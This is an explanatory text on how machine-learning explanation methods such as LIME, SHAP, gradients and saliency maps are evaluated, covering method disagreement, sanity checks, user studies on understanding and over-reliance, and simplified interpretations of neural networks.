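Researchers can test explanations without asking anyone to read them, either by comparing several methods on the same prediction or by applying one method to a model whose behaviour they already know. LIME, SHAP and gradient-based methods often disagree, partly because they measure different things.

### Disagreement about a linear model

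Attributions can differ even when all of them are correct. Suppose a lender's model is

score = 3 × income + 1 × savings

with both amounts in tens of thousands. An applicant has an income of 4 and savings of 5, while the averages are 5 and 1.

| Method | Income | Savings | Meaning of the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 1 | change in score per extra unit |
| Gradient × Input | 12 | 5 | difference from having none |
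| SHAP | −3 | 4 | difference from the average applicant |

The gradient and SHAP differ on which feature matters more and on whether income counts for or against the applicant. Here, SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over slightly altered copies of the input, matches the gradient, and Integrated Gradients, with zero as its reference input, matches Gradient × Input.

Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two conflicting attributions is correct usually makes little sense, because the choice between them depends on which properties the user wants an attribution to have. This holds for the lender's model, but on a complex model a method may also be wrong by its own standard.

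### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Twenty-two said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. Nearly all ignored differences in the raw numbers, because LIME and SHAP use different scales. They cared about the top features, their order and their signs.

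The researchers turned these concerns into six measures. The first four use only the k features whose attributions are largest in absolute value. The last column compares the gradient with SHAP for the loan applicant, with k = 2.

| Measure | Definition | Gradient and SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | share of the top k features that appear in both lists | 1 |
| Rank agreement | share that appear in both lists at the same position | 0 |
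| Sign agreement | share that appear in both lists with the same sign | 0.5 |
| Signed rank agreement | share with the same position and the same sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation between the two rankings, from −1 to 1 | −1 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | share of feature pairs that both rankings put in the same order | 0 |

Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and the four gradient methods above. One of their models was a neural network trained on seven features of 4,937 defendants. Ten of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants, meaning that one method tended to give high ranks to the features that the other ranked low.

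Feature agreement was higher, but the researchers compared the top five features out of seven. Any two such lists share at least three features, so the measure can't fall below 0.6, and two random lists would average 0.71. High feature agreement on a table with few columns is therefore weak evidence that two methods agree.

The gradient and SmoothGrad consistently agreed with each other, as did Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. The lender's model shows the same split. Disagreement was similar or stronger for neural networks compared with logistic regression. Krishna and colleagues suggest that a more complex model makes it harder for any method to find the true explanation, so methods may go wrong in different ways.

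Disagreement was worse on news articles, where each word is a feature. Among the top 11 words, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90, perhaps because their designs are similar. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score individual pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

### How practitioners choose between explanations

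In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations from different methods to 25 people from universities and companies. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the comparisons that included it, and Gradient × Input in 7.0%. Their most common reasons were that one method had better theory behind it or was more recent (a third of the reasons given), that one explanation fitted their intuition better (another third), and that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%).

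None of these reasons involves checking the explanation against the model. Choosing the more intuitive explanation favours plausibility over faithfulness, and could hide errors like the classifier's reliance on the word "Posting", which LIME exposed.

Fourteen participants said they had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them used their own rules of thumb to choose a method, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two used a measure of faithfulness. The paper's summary combines the first two groups and reports them as 86%, which is only twelve people.

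Developers could also try to prevent disagreement when training a model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of agreement between explanation methods as something they can adjust. With more agreement, users wouldn't have to choose between conflicting explanations, but it wouldn't show that the explanations are faithful. For example, some settings of LIME and SHAP give both drugs in the two-drug table an attribution of zero, so the two methods would agree perfectly while making both drugs look irrelevant.

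### Sanity checks for saliency maps

A saliency map can look convincing because it outlines the main object in a photograph, but an edge detector does the same without using the classifier. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. The first test replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, either throughout the network or in one layer at a time, and compared the maps from before and after. Because the weights contain what the network learned in training, a map that helps a developer debug the network should change when they do. The second test compared maps from a network trained on shuffled labels with maps from a properly trained one.

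Some maps barely changed. The 2024 review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* reports that Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed the test, although both had done well on other measures of quality. Guided Backpropagation alters the gradient by discarding negative values as it works back through the network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the weight test and found that every method that left the gradients unaltered responded to the random weights.

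*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the result depends on the images. If a photograph contains one prominent object, a correct map and a simple outline may look alike. The paper therefore used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained networks on labels that depended on only one of them. Both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. The paper concludes that the sanity checks give no reason to prefer one of these methods to the other.

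This reply weakens the case against Guided Backpropagation but supports the original warning against judging maps by their appearance. On ordinary photographs, a viewer still can't tell a map of the network's evidence from an outline of the object.

Passing the test is also weak evidence of faithfulness. A program that used the network's weights only as a seed for random numbers would produce a completely different map whenever the weights changed, so it would pass without explaining anything. Researchers still use the test as a minimum requirement. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image classifier and found that randomizing the weights changed the maps considerably. The original and new maps were more similar by ordinary correlation than by rank correlation, so a method's score depends partly on how the tester measures similarity.

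### Repeated runs and small changes to the input

LIME chooses its variants at random, so two runs on the same case can give different explanations. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent across repeated runs than KernelSHAP. Using four times as many variants roughly halves the random error. Krishna and colleagues used enough samples for the explanations to settle, so chance doesn't account for most of the disagreement they found.

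The 2026 study mainly examined how grouping age, a continuous feature, into bands affects explanations when the classifier is unchanged. For KernelSHAP, this is exactly equivalent to rounding the ages of the person being explained and of everyone in the background data. In all six test conditions, grouping changed SHAP's attribution for age by more than its usual variation between runs, with a median change of 2.4 to 59 times that variation. LIME's attribution changed by more than its usual variation in only two conditions. Its random variation could have hidden an effect in the other four, so this result doesn't show that LIME is less sensitive to the bands.

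Grouping changed the predicted class for only 0.8% to 5.8% of people, but for 45% to 94%, the SHAP attribution changed greatly while the class stayed the same. SHAP may still be faithful, because rounding an age changes the model's input and can move the predicted probability, for example from 0.60 to 0.75, without changing the class. But a reader who sees an attribution for "age" may not know that it refers to a rounded age, or that different bands would have given a different number.

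It's harder to say how much an explanation should change between two nearly identical people. If a lender's model rejects everyone who earns less than 50,000 and approves everyone else, applicants who earn 49,990 and 50,010 should get different explanations. A method that gave everyone the same explanation would be perfectly stable but useless. Giving similar people different explanations is therefore a flaw in a method only where the model behaves similarly for them.

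Not every misleading explanation is an accident, because developers can also make explanations look harmless on purpose.

### Functions with known answers

When researchers write the model themselves, they can compare an explanation with the truth. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, use a model with two features, each either 0 or 1:

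| First feature | Second feature | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

If both features are 1, the output is 1, and the first feature alone guarantees that output. If all four inputs are equally common, the expected output is 0.75 when neither feature is known and 1.25 when only the second is known. Revealing the first feature brings the expected output to 1 in both cases, a change of +0.25 in one and −0.25 in the other. SHAP averages these changes, so the first feature's exact value is zero. The second feature gets 0.25, although changing it would not change the output.

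These researchers call a set of features sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the prediction. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set from which no feature can be removed without losing that guarantee. In the example, only the first feature is relevant.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) compared relevance with exact Shapley values for all 65,534 non-constant functions that give a yes or no from four yes-or-no features. In 61.7% of the functions, an irrelevant feature had a larger absolute Shapley value than a relevant one for at least one of the 16 inputs. By the paper's totals, this happened for about 10% of inputs across all the functions, and an irrelevant feature had the largest absolute value of all for only 0.16%. Most of these functions are closer to random tables than to trained models, so these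 percentages don't show how often the problem occurs in practice.

The published version of the article, *Explainability is Not a Game*, shows how strongly SHAP values can depend on unrelated cases. Two decision trees predict how many extracurricular activities a student will take up. Both predict one activity for every honours student and none for non-honours students who don't study arts. They differ only for non-honours students who study arts, for whom the first tree predicts 4 activities if they come from a non-urban home and 7 if they come from an urban one, while the second predicts 2 and 3. The table gives the SHAP values for an honours student from an urban home who studies sciences, assuming all combinations of features are equally common.

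| Feature | First tree | Second tree |
|---|---|---|
| Honours student | 0 | 0.28 |
| Urban home | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Studies sciences | −0.50 | −0.22 |

The first tree's explanation gives no weight to the only feature that affects the honours student's prediction. The second tree's explanation ranks that feature highest, even though both trees make the same predictions for honours students.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that models from different families can make the same predictions but have SHAP explanations that disagree. It also points out that standard benchmarks such as OpenXAI test explanations of one chosen model, so they don't measure how much an explanation depends on that choice.

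### Is relevance the right standard?

Shapley values and relevance are different measures, so a mismatch doesn't by itself show that either is wrong. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) reply to this objection in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*. They argue that irrelevant features should have no importance because they never appear in a smallest set of changes that alters the prediction.

Their reply is convincing for someone who wants to know what would change a prediction. In the first tree, the student's prediction falls from one activity to none if she stops being an honours student. As long as she remains one, neither her home nor her subject can change it. A reader who took the SHAP value of zero for honours status to mean "no effect" would be wrong under any definition of relevance. But SHAP divides up the difference between this prediction and the average one, and zero is the correct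 share for honours status. Létoffé and colleagues define "misleading" as disagreeing with relevance, so their general claim that SHAP misleads depends partly on that definition.

Relevance is also a strict standard, because a single possible input, however rare, can make a feature count as relevant. For numerical outputs, the analyst has to decide how large a change matters.

*The Explanation Game* (2025) traces the problem to SHAP's value function rather than Shapley's formula. The corrected version sets v(S) to 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction, and to 0 otherwise. In the two-feature example, this gives 1 to the first feature and 0 to the second. On the two-drug table, fixing one drug never guarantees the outcome, so both drugs get 0.5 for every patient. These scores correctly show that both drugs matter, but a doctor can't tell from them whether to withdraw one drug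 or both.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the corrected scores with ordinary SHAP on 11 datasets. They measured how similar the two feature rankings were on a scale from 0 to 1, giving more weight to the top features. Average similarity ranged from 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers to about zero on images of handwritten digits. The two definitions therefore rank features very differently on some trained models, but the comparison can't show which ranking is more useful.

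### Dropping features with small SHAP values

Scientists often average a feature's absolute SHAP values over a dataset and drop the feature if the average is small. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, prove that this can remove a feature the model depends on. They constructed a model with two features for data points that lie on a ring. Its output clearly depends on both features, but one has a SHAP value of zero at every point on the ring. This happens because interventional SHAP also runs the model on combinations of values outside the ring, and the outputs there cancel the feature's effect.

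Their solution is to shuffle each column of the data separately before calculating the SHAP values. The average then covers the artificial combinations as well as the real ones, so a small average justifies dropping the feature. They prove this for KernelSHAP's own output, whether or not it is close to the true SHAP values. Shuffling can make an analyst keep a feature that matters only for impossible combinations, but this is usually less harmful than dropping one that the model depends on.

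### Why deletion tests can mislead

Researchers rarely know the correct explanation for a trained model's output, so they often use deletion tests. They remove the features that an explanation ranks highest and measure how much the output changes. A large change is supposed to mean that the explanation is faithful.

As with SHAP, "removing" a feature means replacing its value. For the loan applicant, the choice of replacement determines which explanation wins:

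| Change to one feature | Effect on score if applied to income | Effect if applied to savings | Matching method |
|---|---|---|---|
| set to zero | −12 | −5 | Gradient × Input |
| set to the average | +3 | −4 | SHAP |

A test that uses zeros favours an explanation that puts income first, while a test that uses averages favours one that puts savings first. As in Chen and colleagues' test on loan applicants, each test gives a better score to the method that makes the same comparison as the test. Such differences may be one reason why, as Sarpong and Commey note, evaluations on the same benchmarks have produced incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful.

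Replacing parts of an image with grey patches may produce a picture unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because the picture is strange rather than because the patches cover important evidence. Remove and Retrain, a test that Krishna and colleagues describe, avoids this problem by retraining the model without the deleted features. This requires access to the training process, which many users don't have. It also measures a new model instead of the one that the explanation describes. Suppose two columns are identical and the original model uses only the first. An explanation that identifies the first column as important is correct, but a model retrained without that column can use the second and predict just as well, which makes the explanation look wrong.

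Deletion tests can also miss interactions. For the patient on both drugs, deleting either drug first changes the output from 0 to 1, and deleting the other changes it back to 0, so the test gives every ranking of the two drugs the same score. An explanation that led a doctor to withdraw both drugs would score as well as any other.

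## Do people understand simple models and explanations correctly?

An explanation can match the model and still give its reader a false idea of it. Comparing explanations with models, or with each other, can't reveal this, so researchers also run experiments with readers. These experiments measure four things. Felt understanding is how well people think they understand a model, and measured understanding is how well they answer questions about it. Trust is their confidence in the model, which researchers measure by asking them or by checking how closely they follow its advice. Decision quality is how good their final decisions are.

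### A model with two features or eight

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments with 3,800 online workers. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood, most of them with help from a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and its distance from the subway. The model used all eight facts for some participants and only floor area and the number of bathrooms for others. Half of each group saw the model's weights, and the rest saw the model as a black box. Both models gave the same predictions for the ordinary apartments in the test, so the groups differed only in what they saw of the model.

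For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. The table shows the results for ten ordinary apartments. The average price was $1.2 million.

| What participants saw | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Gap between own estimate and model | Error in own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, weights visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
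| Eight features, weights visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, black box | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, black box | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

The two-feature model with visible weights was by far the easiest to predict, as one would expect from Lipton's idea of simulatability. Seeing the weights helped only when there were few of them. People who saw eight weights predicted the model's output less accurately than people who saw none.

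Higher measured understanding didn't lead to better decisions. People who saw the two-feature model's weights said they were slightly more confident in its predictions than people given the eight-feature black box, but they didn't follow it more closely. The difference in confidence also disappeared in a repeat of the experiment. With every version of the model, people did much better than those without one but worse than the model alone, so following it more closely would have helped them.

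### Noticing a model's mistakes

Many people expect a readable model to make it easier to spot when they should ignore its prediction. The apartment model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. Anyone who could see the weights had the information to work out why.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and her co-authors expected these participants to correct the mistake more often than people with a black box, but these participants' estimates stayed closer to the model's price. The researchers had invented this apartment, so it had no true price, but they also used a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People without a model made the smallest errors on the real apartment, people with a black box made larger ones, and people who saw the weights made the largest. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and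 prices closer to the American average, showed the same pattern.

In a third experiment, 1,000 participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and then revised their estimates. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the model with

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who raises their estimate from $1 million to $1.2 million when the model predicts $1.4 million has moved halfway to the prediction, which is a weight of advice of 0.5. The clear two-feature model again had no more influence on people's estimates than the eight-feature black box. This time, though, people who saw the model's weights were no worse at correcting its mistakes than people who didn't.

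One possible reason is that making their own estimates first made participants look carefully at each apartment. To test this, the researchers gave 800 people the two-feature model and warned half of them when an apartment was unusual. Without the warning, people who saw the weights valued the three-bathroom apartment at $1.43 million on average, compared with $1.32 million for people with the black box. With the warning, both groups valued it at $1.27 million on average.

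These results suggest that the visible weights drew attention away from the apartment. This is an inference, because the experiments didn't record where people looked or what they were thinking, but it fits the pattern across all four experiments. It also suggests two easy remedies: asking users for their own judgement first, and telling them when a case is unlike most others.

### Are simple types of model easier to understand?

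Other interpretable models might be easier to read than a linear model, even one with only eight weights. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) compared several types by surveying 168 people who worked in schools about models that predict whether a student will fail, and 168 people who worked in real estate about models that predict whether a house will sell for at least $645,000.

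Each participant saw one interpretable model, either a decision tree with its diagram or a linear regression with its formula. They also saw a random forest, with or without SHAP values. They predicted each model's output for one student or house, named its most important feature overall, and rated how well they understood the model and how confusing it was.

On average, people did no better on either question with the interpretable models. They were best at predicting the outputs of the random forest, when it was shown without SHAP values in the education survey and with them in the housing survey. They also rated the interpretable models as more confusing. With decision trees, many people named the feature at the top of the tree as the most important, whether or not it was. The top split applies to every case, but a feature used in several later splits can matter more.

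Bell and colleagues conclude that black boxes may be as explainable to users as interpretable models, but several features of their study weaken the evidence for this. Each person answered only one question of each kind per model, so a real difference could be hard to detect. A teacher might also guess correctly that a model will predict failure for a student with many absences without knowing anything about the model. Everyone saw a ranking of features by overall importance, which already contained the answer to the second question. People with a decision tree also saw a diagram, which could have distracted them from the ranking.

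The survey shows that a readable model can mislead people who don't know how to read it. It doesn't show that anyone understood how the random forest worked, and Bell and colleagues note that users can understand what a black box does without understanding how it does it. Nobody in the survey had to make a decision with a model's help, so it provides no evidence about decision quality.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

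Most people think they know how a zip works until they have to explain it. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) called this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a study of individual differences in the illusion, describes their procedure. Participants rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zips and can openers, from 1 to 7. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell. People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

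People may overestimate their understanding for several reasons. Those who can name the parts of a device may assume that they know how the parts work together. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate something with knowing its mechanism. According to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, people may also mistake information they could easily get from a search engine or an AI system for knowledge they already have.

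Feature attributions seem likely to produce the same illusion, because they list the parts of a prediction without showing how they combine. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested this with a random forest that predicted whether borrowers would default. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests in which colours showed the SHAP value of each entry. For example, having three or more dependents lowered one applicant's predicted risk by seven percentage points. Participants could also look up other requests and enter invented ones.

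Forty people took part with a moderator, and 107 took part online without one. At each stage they rated their understanding from 1 to 7. A rating of 4 meant knowing the relative importance of the features, and 7 meant also knowing the effects of individual values and possible interactions.

| Stage | With moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing any explanations | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the SHAP values | 4.60 | 4.75 |
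| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After predicting the model's outputs | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing how well they had done | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Measured understanding was low. Participants answered eight multiple-choice questions about the model's outputs. Random guessing would give about 1.9 correct answers, while the moderated group averaged 2.85 and the online group 2.66. Online participants spent an average of 3.8 minutes exploring the explanations, and the moderated group spent 9.8 minutes.

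By the end, the online group rated their understanding lower than before they had seen any explanations. Everyone saw the SHAP values before taking the test, so the lower ratings don't show that the values taught them nothing. Disappointment at a poor score may also explain some of the final drop. In the original experiments, just trying to write an explanation made people less confident, but Chromik and colleagues found no significant drop at that stage online. People may not notice how vague their account of a model is until they see it fail.

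### Data scientists and misleading plots

Data scientists should be harder to mislead, because they know how to build models and what can go wrong with data. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave eleven of them an income dataset with planted errors. Six used plots from an EBM, and five used SHAP plots of a boosted-tree model.

One planted error resembled the filled-in values in the intensive-care data. The researchers replaced the ages of 10% of the people who earned more than $50,000 with the average age, 38, so predicted income jumped at that age. Only four of the eleven data scientists questioned the jump. One of the others said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Only one person noticed another problem, which was that one category of employer appeared under three names.

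On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence that they understood the plots at 5.6 out of 7. Several trusted the tools because they were publicly available and popular. Experts can use a readable curve to find an error, but many will rationalize the error instead.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw correct plots, and the others saw plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. People who saw the rearranged plots were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they weren't responding only to the presence of a plot. But few in any group mentioned suspicions, and the rearrangement didn't significantly change how ready they thought the model was for use. Overall, about two-thirds rated the models favourably for deployment.

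People shown EBM plots answered questions about the plots more accurately than people shown SHAP plots, and found the work less demanding. They were also more sceptical of the model when the plots were wrong. This is some of the best evidence that an interpretable model can be easier to read than an explanation of a black box. The two models had nearly the same test accuracy, so a difference in accuracy doesn't explain the result.

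### Reading too much into a correct explanation

People can draw false conclusions from accurate plots, not just from false, rearranged ones. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024), Xuan, Small and colleagues showed 200 people in Britain explanations of two models that predicted disease risk, a logistic regression with seven features and a decision tree with three. Because both models were readable, the researchers could check that every explanation was faithful.

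Participants saw four kinds of explanation and judged two statements about each as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to determine whether one statement was true, but not the other, so "impossible to infer" was the right answer to half of the questions.

| Explanation | What it states | What it leaves open | Correct answers about what it states |
|---|---|---|---|
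| Ranking of features | how important each feature is overall | whether a feature raises or lowers a prediction | 68% |
| Plot of two features | how changing them affects one person's prediction | how important they are | 85% |
| Counterfactual | a change that would alter the prediction | how important the changed features are | 53% |
| The model itself | how the model is built | the combined impact of features | 50% |

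Most people didn't notice when an explanation gave them too little information to judge a statement. Only 39% noticed with counterfactuals, and fewer did with the other three types of explanation. On average, participants chose "impossible to infer" 1.9 times out of eight, although it was the right answer four times. The ranking and the plot, which people understood best, also led to more unsupported conclusions than the counterfactual. For example, many people who saw a ranking concluded from it that a higher insulin level would raise the predicted risk.

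With both the ranking and the model itself, people who drew an unsupported conclusion were more confident than people who recognised that they couldn't tell.

Such conclusions can still be reasonable in ordinary conversation. A doctor who discusses a patient's weight and blood sugar has presumably chosen them because they matter. In this experiment, software picked the two features in each plot at random from those the model used. Readers who assumed these were the most important features were relying on a conversational convention that didn't apply.

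SHAP values can lead to similar mistakes, such as an applicant reading a negative value for income as advice to earn less. Telling people what each explanation leaves out might help, but the list could be very long. Xuan and colleagues suggest showing complementary explanations together, such as a ranking of features alongside a counterfactual. They didn't test this, and the eight-weight model in the apartment experiment suggests that more information could also confuse people.

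### Trust and over-reliance

Developers often offer explanations to increase trust. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 90 studies, found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. But more trust is useful only if people trust the correct predictions. Researchers use the term over-reliance for following a model when it is wrong.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) tested an assistant that explained an AI system's advice in conversation. People who trusted the system more were more likely to accept its advice when it was right and they had been wrong, but less likely to keep their own correct answer when it was wrong. People who felt they understood the system better also tended to over-rely on it, while those who did better on questions about its features made better decisions with its help. These are correlations, so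 they don't prove that raising measured understanding would improve decisions. But they suggest that asking users whether an explanation was helpful is a bad way to test it, because people it has misled may say yes.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help people and an AI system make better decisions together. Participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative and answered questions from a law-school admission test. The AI system was about as accurate as they were, so each had a chance to correct the other. People helped by the system did better than either alone, but adding explanations did not improve their results further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer whether it was right or wrong.

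An explanation that leads people to accept more advice, both correct and wrong, can leave their accuracy unchanged or reduce it. Suppose an explanation raises the share of correct advice people accept from 80% to 90%, and the share of wrong advice they accept from 40% to 60%. The questions have yes-or-no answers, so anyone who rejects wrong advice gets the right answer.

| Correct advice in 100 cases | Correct decisions gained | Correct decisions lost | Net change |
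|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 8 | 4 | +4 |
| 60 | 6 | 8 | −2 |

The same explanation therefore helps with the better system but does harm with the worse one. An experiment that uses only an accurate system could make a merely persuasive explanation look useful.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested good and bad AI systems in a randomised study of 457 hospital clinicians. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from a systematically biased model, which might, for example, give every patient aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the X-ray regions that influenced the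 prediction. For the biased model, these highlighted areas unrelated to the diagnosis.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps should have warned clinicians about the biased model, which had lowered their accuracy by eleven points, but the maps recovered only about two of those points. Even that gain could have been due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The study therefore doesn't rule out a useful benefit, but even a gain of 7.2 points would not have made up the whole loss. As with the husky and the flute, a heat map doesn't show how the model used the area it highlights, and a busy doctor can easily assume a sensible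 reason.

### When explanations help

People over-rely on AI advice partly because accepting it is easier than checking it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared ordinary explanations with designs that forced people to think before accepting an answer. The 199 participants chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Depending on the design, they had to choose before seeing the advice, wait for it, or ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and its explanation immediately, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The designs worked better for people who enjoy demanding mental work.

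Explanations can reduce over-reliance on AI if they make its answers easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which 731 people tried to solve mazes with an AI system's help. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard to solve but the explanation was easy to check. Higher pay for correct answers also reduced it.

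A marked path through a maze is an unusually good explanation because anyone can follow it and see whether it reaches the exit. A feature attribution rarely allows such a check. A doctor who learns that each of two drugs accounts for −0.25 of a prediction cannot tell from this whether the prediction is right. A rule such as "the patient recovers on exactly one drug" is much more useful to her because she can compare it with the patients she has treated.

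### From online workers to experts

Most of these participants were online workers doing unfamiliar tasks for a small payment. They had little reason to study a model closely and no chance to learn from months of using it. Guessing a model's output is also an artificial task, since in practice the computer supplies the output. The effect sizes therefore probably don't carry over to a hospital or a bank.

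The kinds of mistakes generalize better. The data scientists accepted suspicious plots, and the clinicians followed a biased model despite heat maps that highlighted the wrong places. *Understanding, fast and shallow* notes that researchers have found the illusion of explanatory depth in experts as well as novices.

Expertise helps, but more with some tasks than others. In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, more experienced data scientists were less inclined to approve a model after seeing nonsensical explanations. In the experiment by Xuan and colleagues, people with a technical background were better at understanding what an explanation stated, but not clearly better at recognising what it left open. Knowledge of the subject may matter more than knowledge of models. For example, an estate agent would probably question the price a model predicted for a tiny apartment with three bathrooms,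 regardless of the model's weights.

The clinicians' study is the closest of these experiments to expert practice, but it used written cases and an unfamiliar system. Doctors who use a model every day might learn where it fails, or they might stop checking it. A hospital could find out by running a trial in which its own staff see some cases the model is known to get wrong, and counting how often they follow the model on those cases.

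## Do a neural network's inner parts or written reasoning explain it better?

The explanations in those experiments mostly described how a model's output depends on its inputs. Researchers can also look for explanations in the numbers a neural network calculates between input and output, and in the reasoning that many language models write before they answer. Both give information that LIME and SHAP don't, but both simplify what the network does.

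### Why researchers look inside networks

Two networks can agree on every case that anyone has tested and still calculate their outputs differently. Suppose A and B are now the doses of the two drugs, from 0 for none to 1 for a full dose, and two developers each train a small network on the two-drug table. The networks happen to learn these formulas:

network 1: (A + B) − 2 · max(0, A + B − 1)

network 2: max(0, A − B) + max(0, B − A)

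The function max(0, …), which replaces negative numbers with zero, is a standard part of neural networks.

| Doses | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| neither drug | 0 | 0 |
| full dose of one drug | 1 | 1 |
| full dose of both | 0 | 0 |
| half dose of both | 1 | 0 |

Both networks reproduce the original table, so SHAP gives them identical attributions if every background patient takes either a full dose or none of each drug. Yet the networks make opposite predictions for a patient on half a dose of each. Someone who could read the formulas would know this without having to think of testing half doses.

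With language models, researchers also want to know the steps between input and output. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, the AI company Anthropic. The model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A feature attribution could show that the answer depends on "capital" and "Dallas", but not whether the network identifies Texas as an intermediate step. Researchers who find something inside the network that seems to stand for Texas can change it and see whether the answer changes.

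This approach is called mechanistic interpretability. Its main difficulty is that a completely faithful account of a large network may be too long to read. Researchers therefore usually simplify the network, then interpret the simplified version.

### Simplified networks on unfamiliar data

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether such a simplified version still behaves like the original on new kinds of data. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on 200,000 strings of brackets, with 20 kinds of bracket nested up to ten deep. After "([]{", for example, the only closing bracket allowed is "}". The test covered closing brackets at least ten positions after their matching opening brackets.

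Each network had two layers. The first seemed to compute how deeply nested each position was, and the second used that depth to find the most recent bracket still open. It did this by comparing lists of numbers that described the positions. The researchers shortened these lists with singular value decomposition, which keeps the directions in which the numbers vary most and drops the rest.

With only four dimensions, the simplified network made the same prediction as the original on nearly 100% of strings with familiar structures. On strings with a new pattern of opening and closing brackets, the original was almost always right, but the simplified network often gave a different answer. On strings with deeper nesting than any in training, the original was right about 75% of the time. Even a version with eight dimensions did poorly at depths of 11 and 12, where the original did well.

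The simplified networks seem to have kept coarse information, such as whether a depth is odd or even, and lost finer distinctions. Suppose a network could only distinguish odd depths from even ones, and had to continue the string "([{}]". The bracket still open is "(", at depth 1, but the most recent opening bracket at an odd depth is "{", at depth 3, so the network would predict "}" instead of ")". In a shallower string, such as "([]", it would correctly predict ")".

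Another simplification made the second layer look only at the single position it scored highest. The simplified model matched the original except on strings with deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. A researcher who relied on it would have overestimated the original's accuracy on those strings. Because simplified versions can be more or less accurate than the original, there is no simple way to correct for the error.

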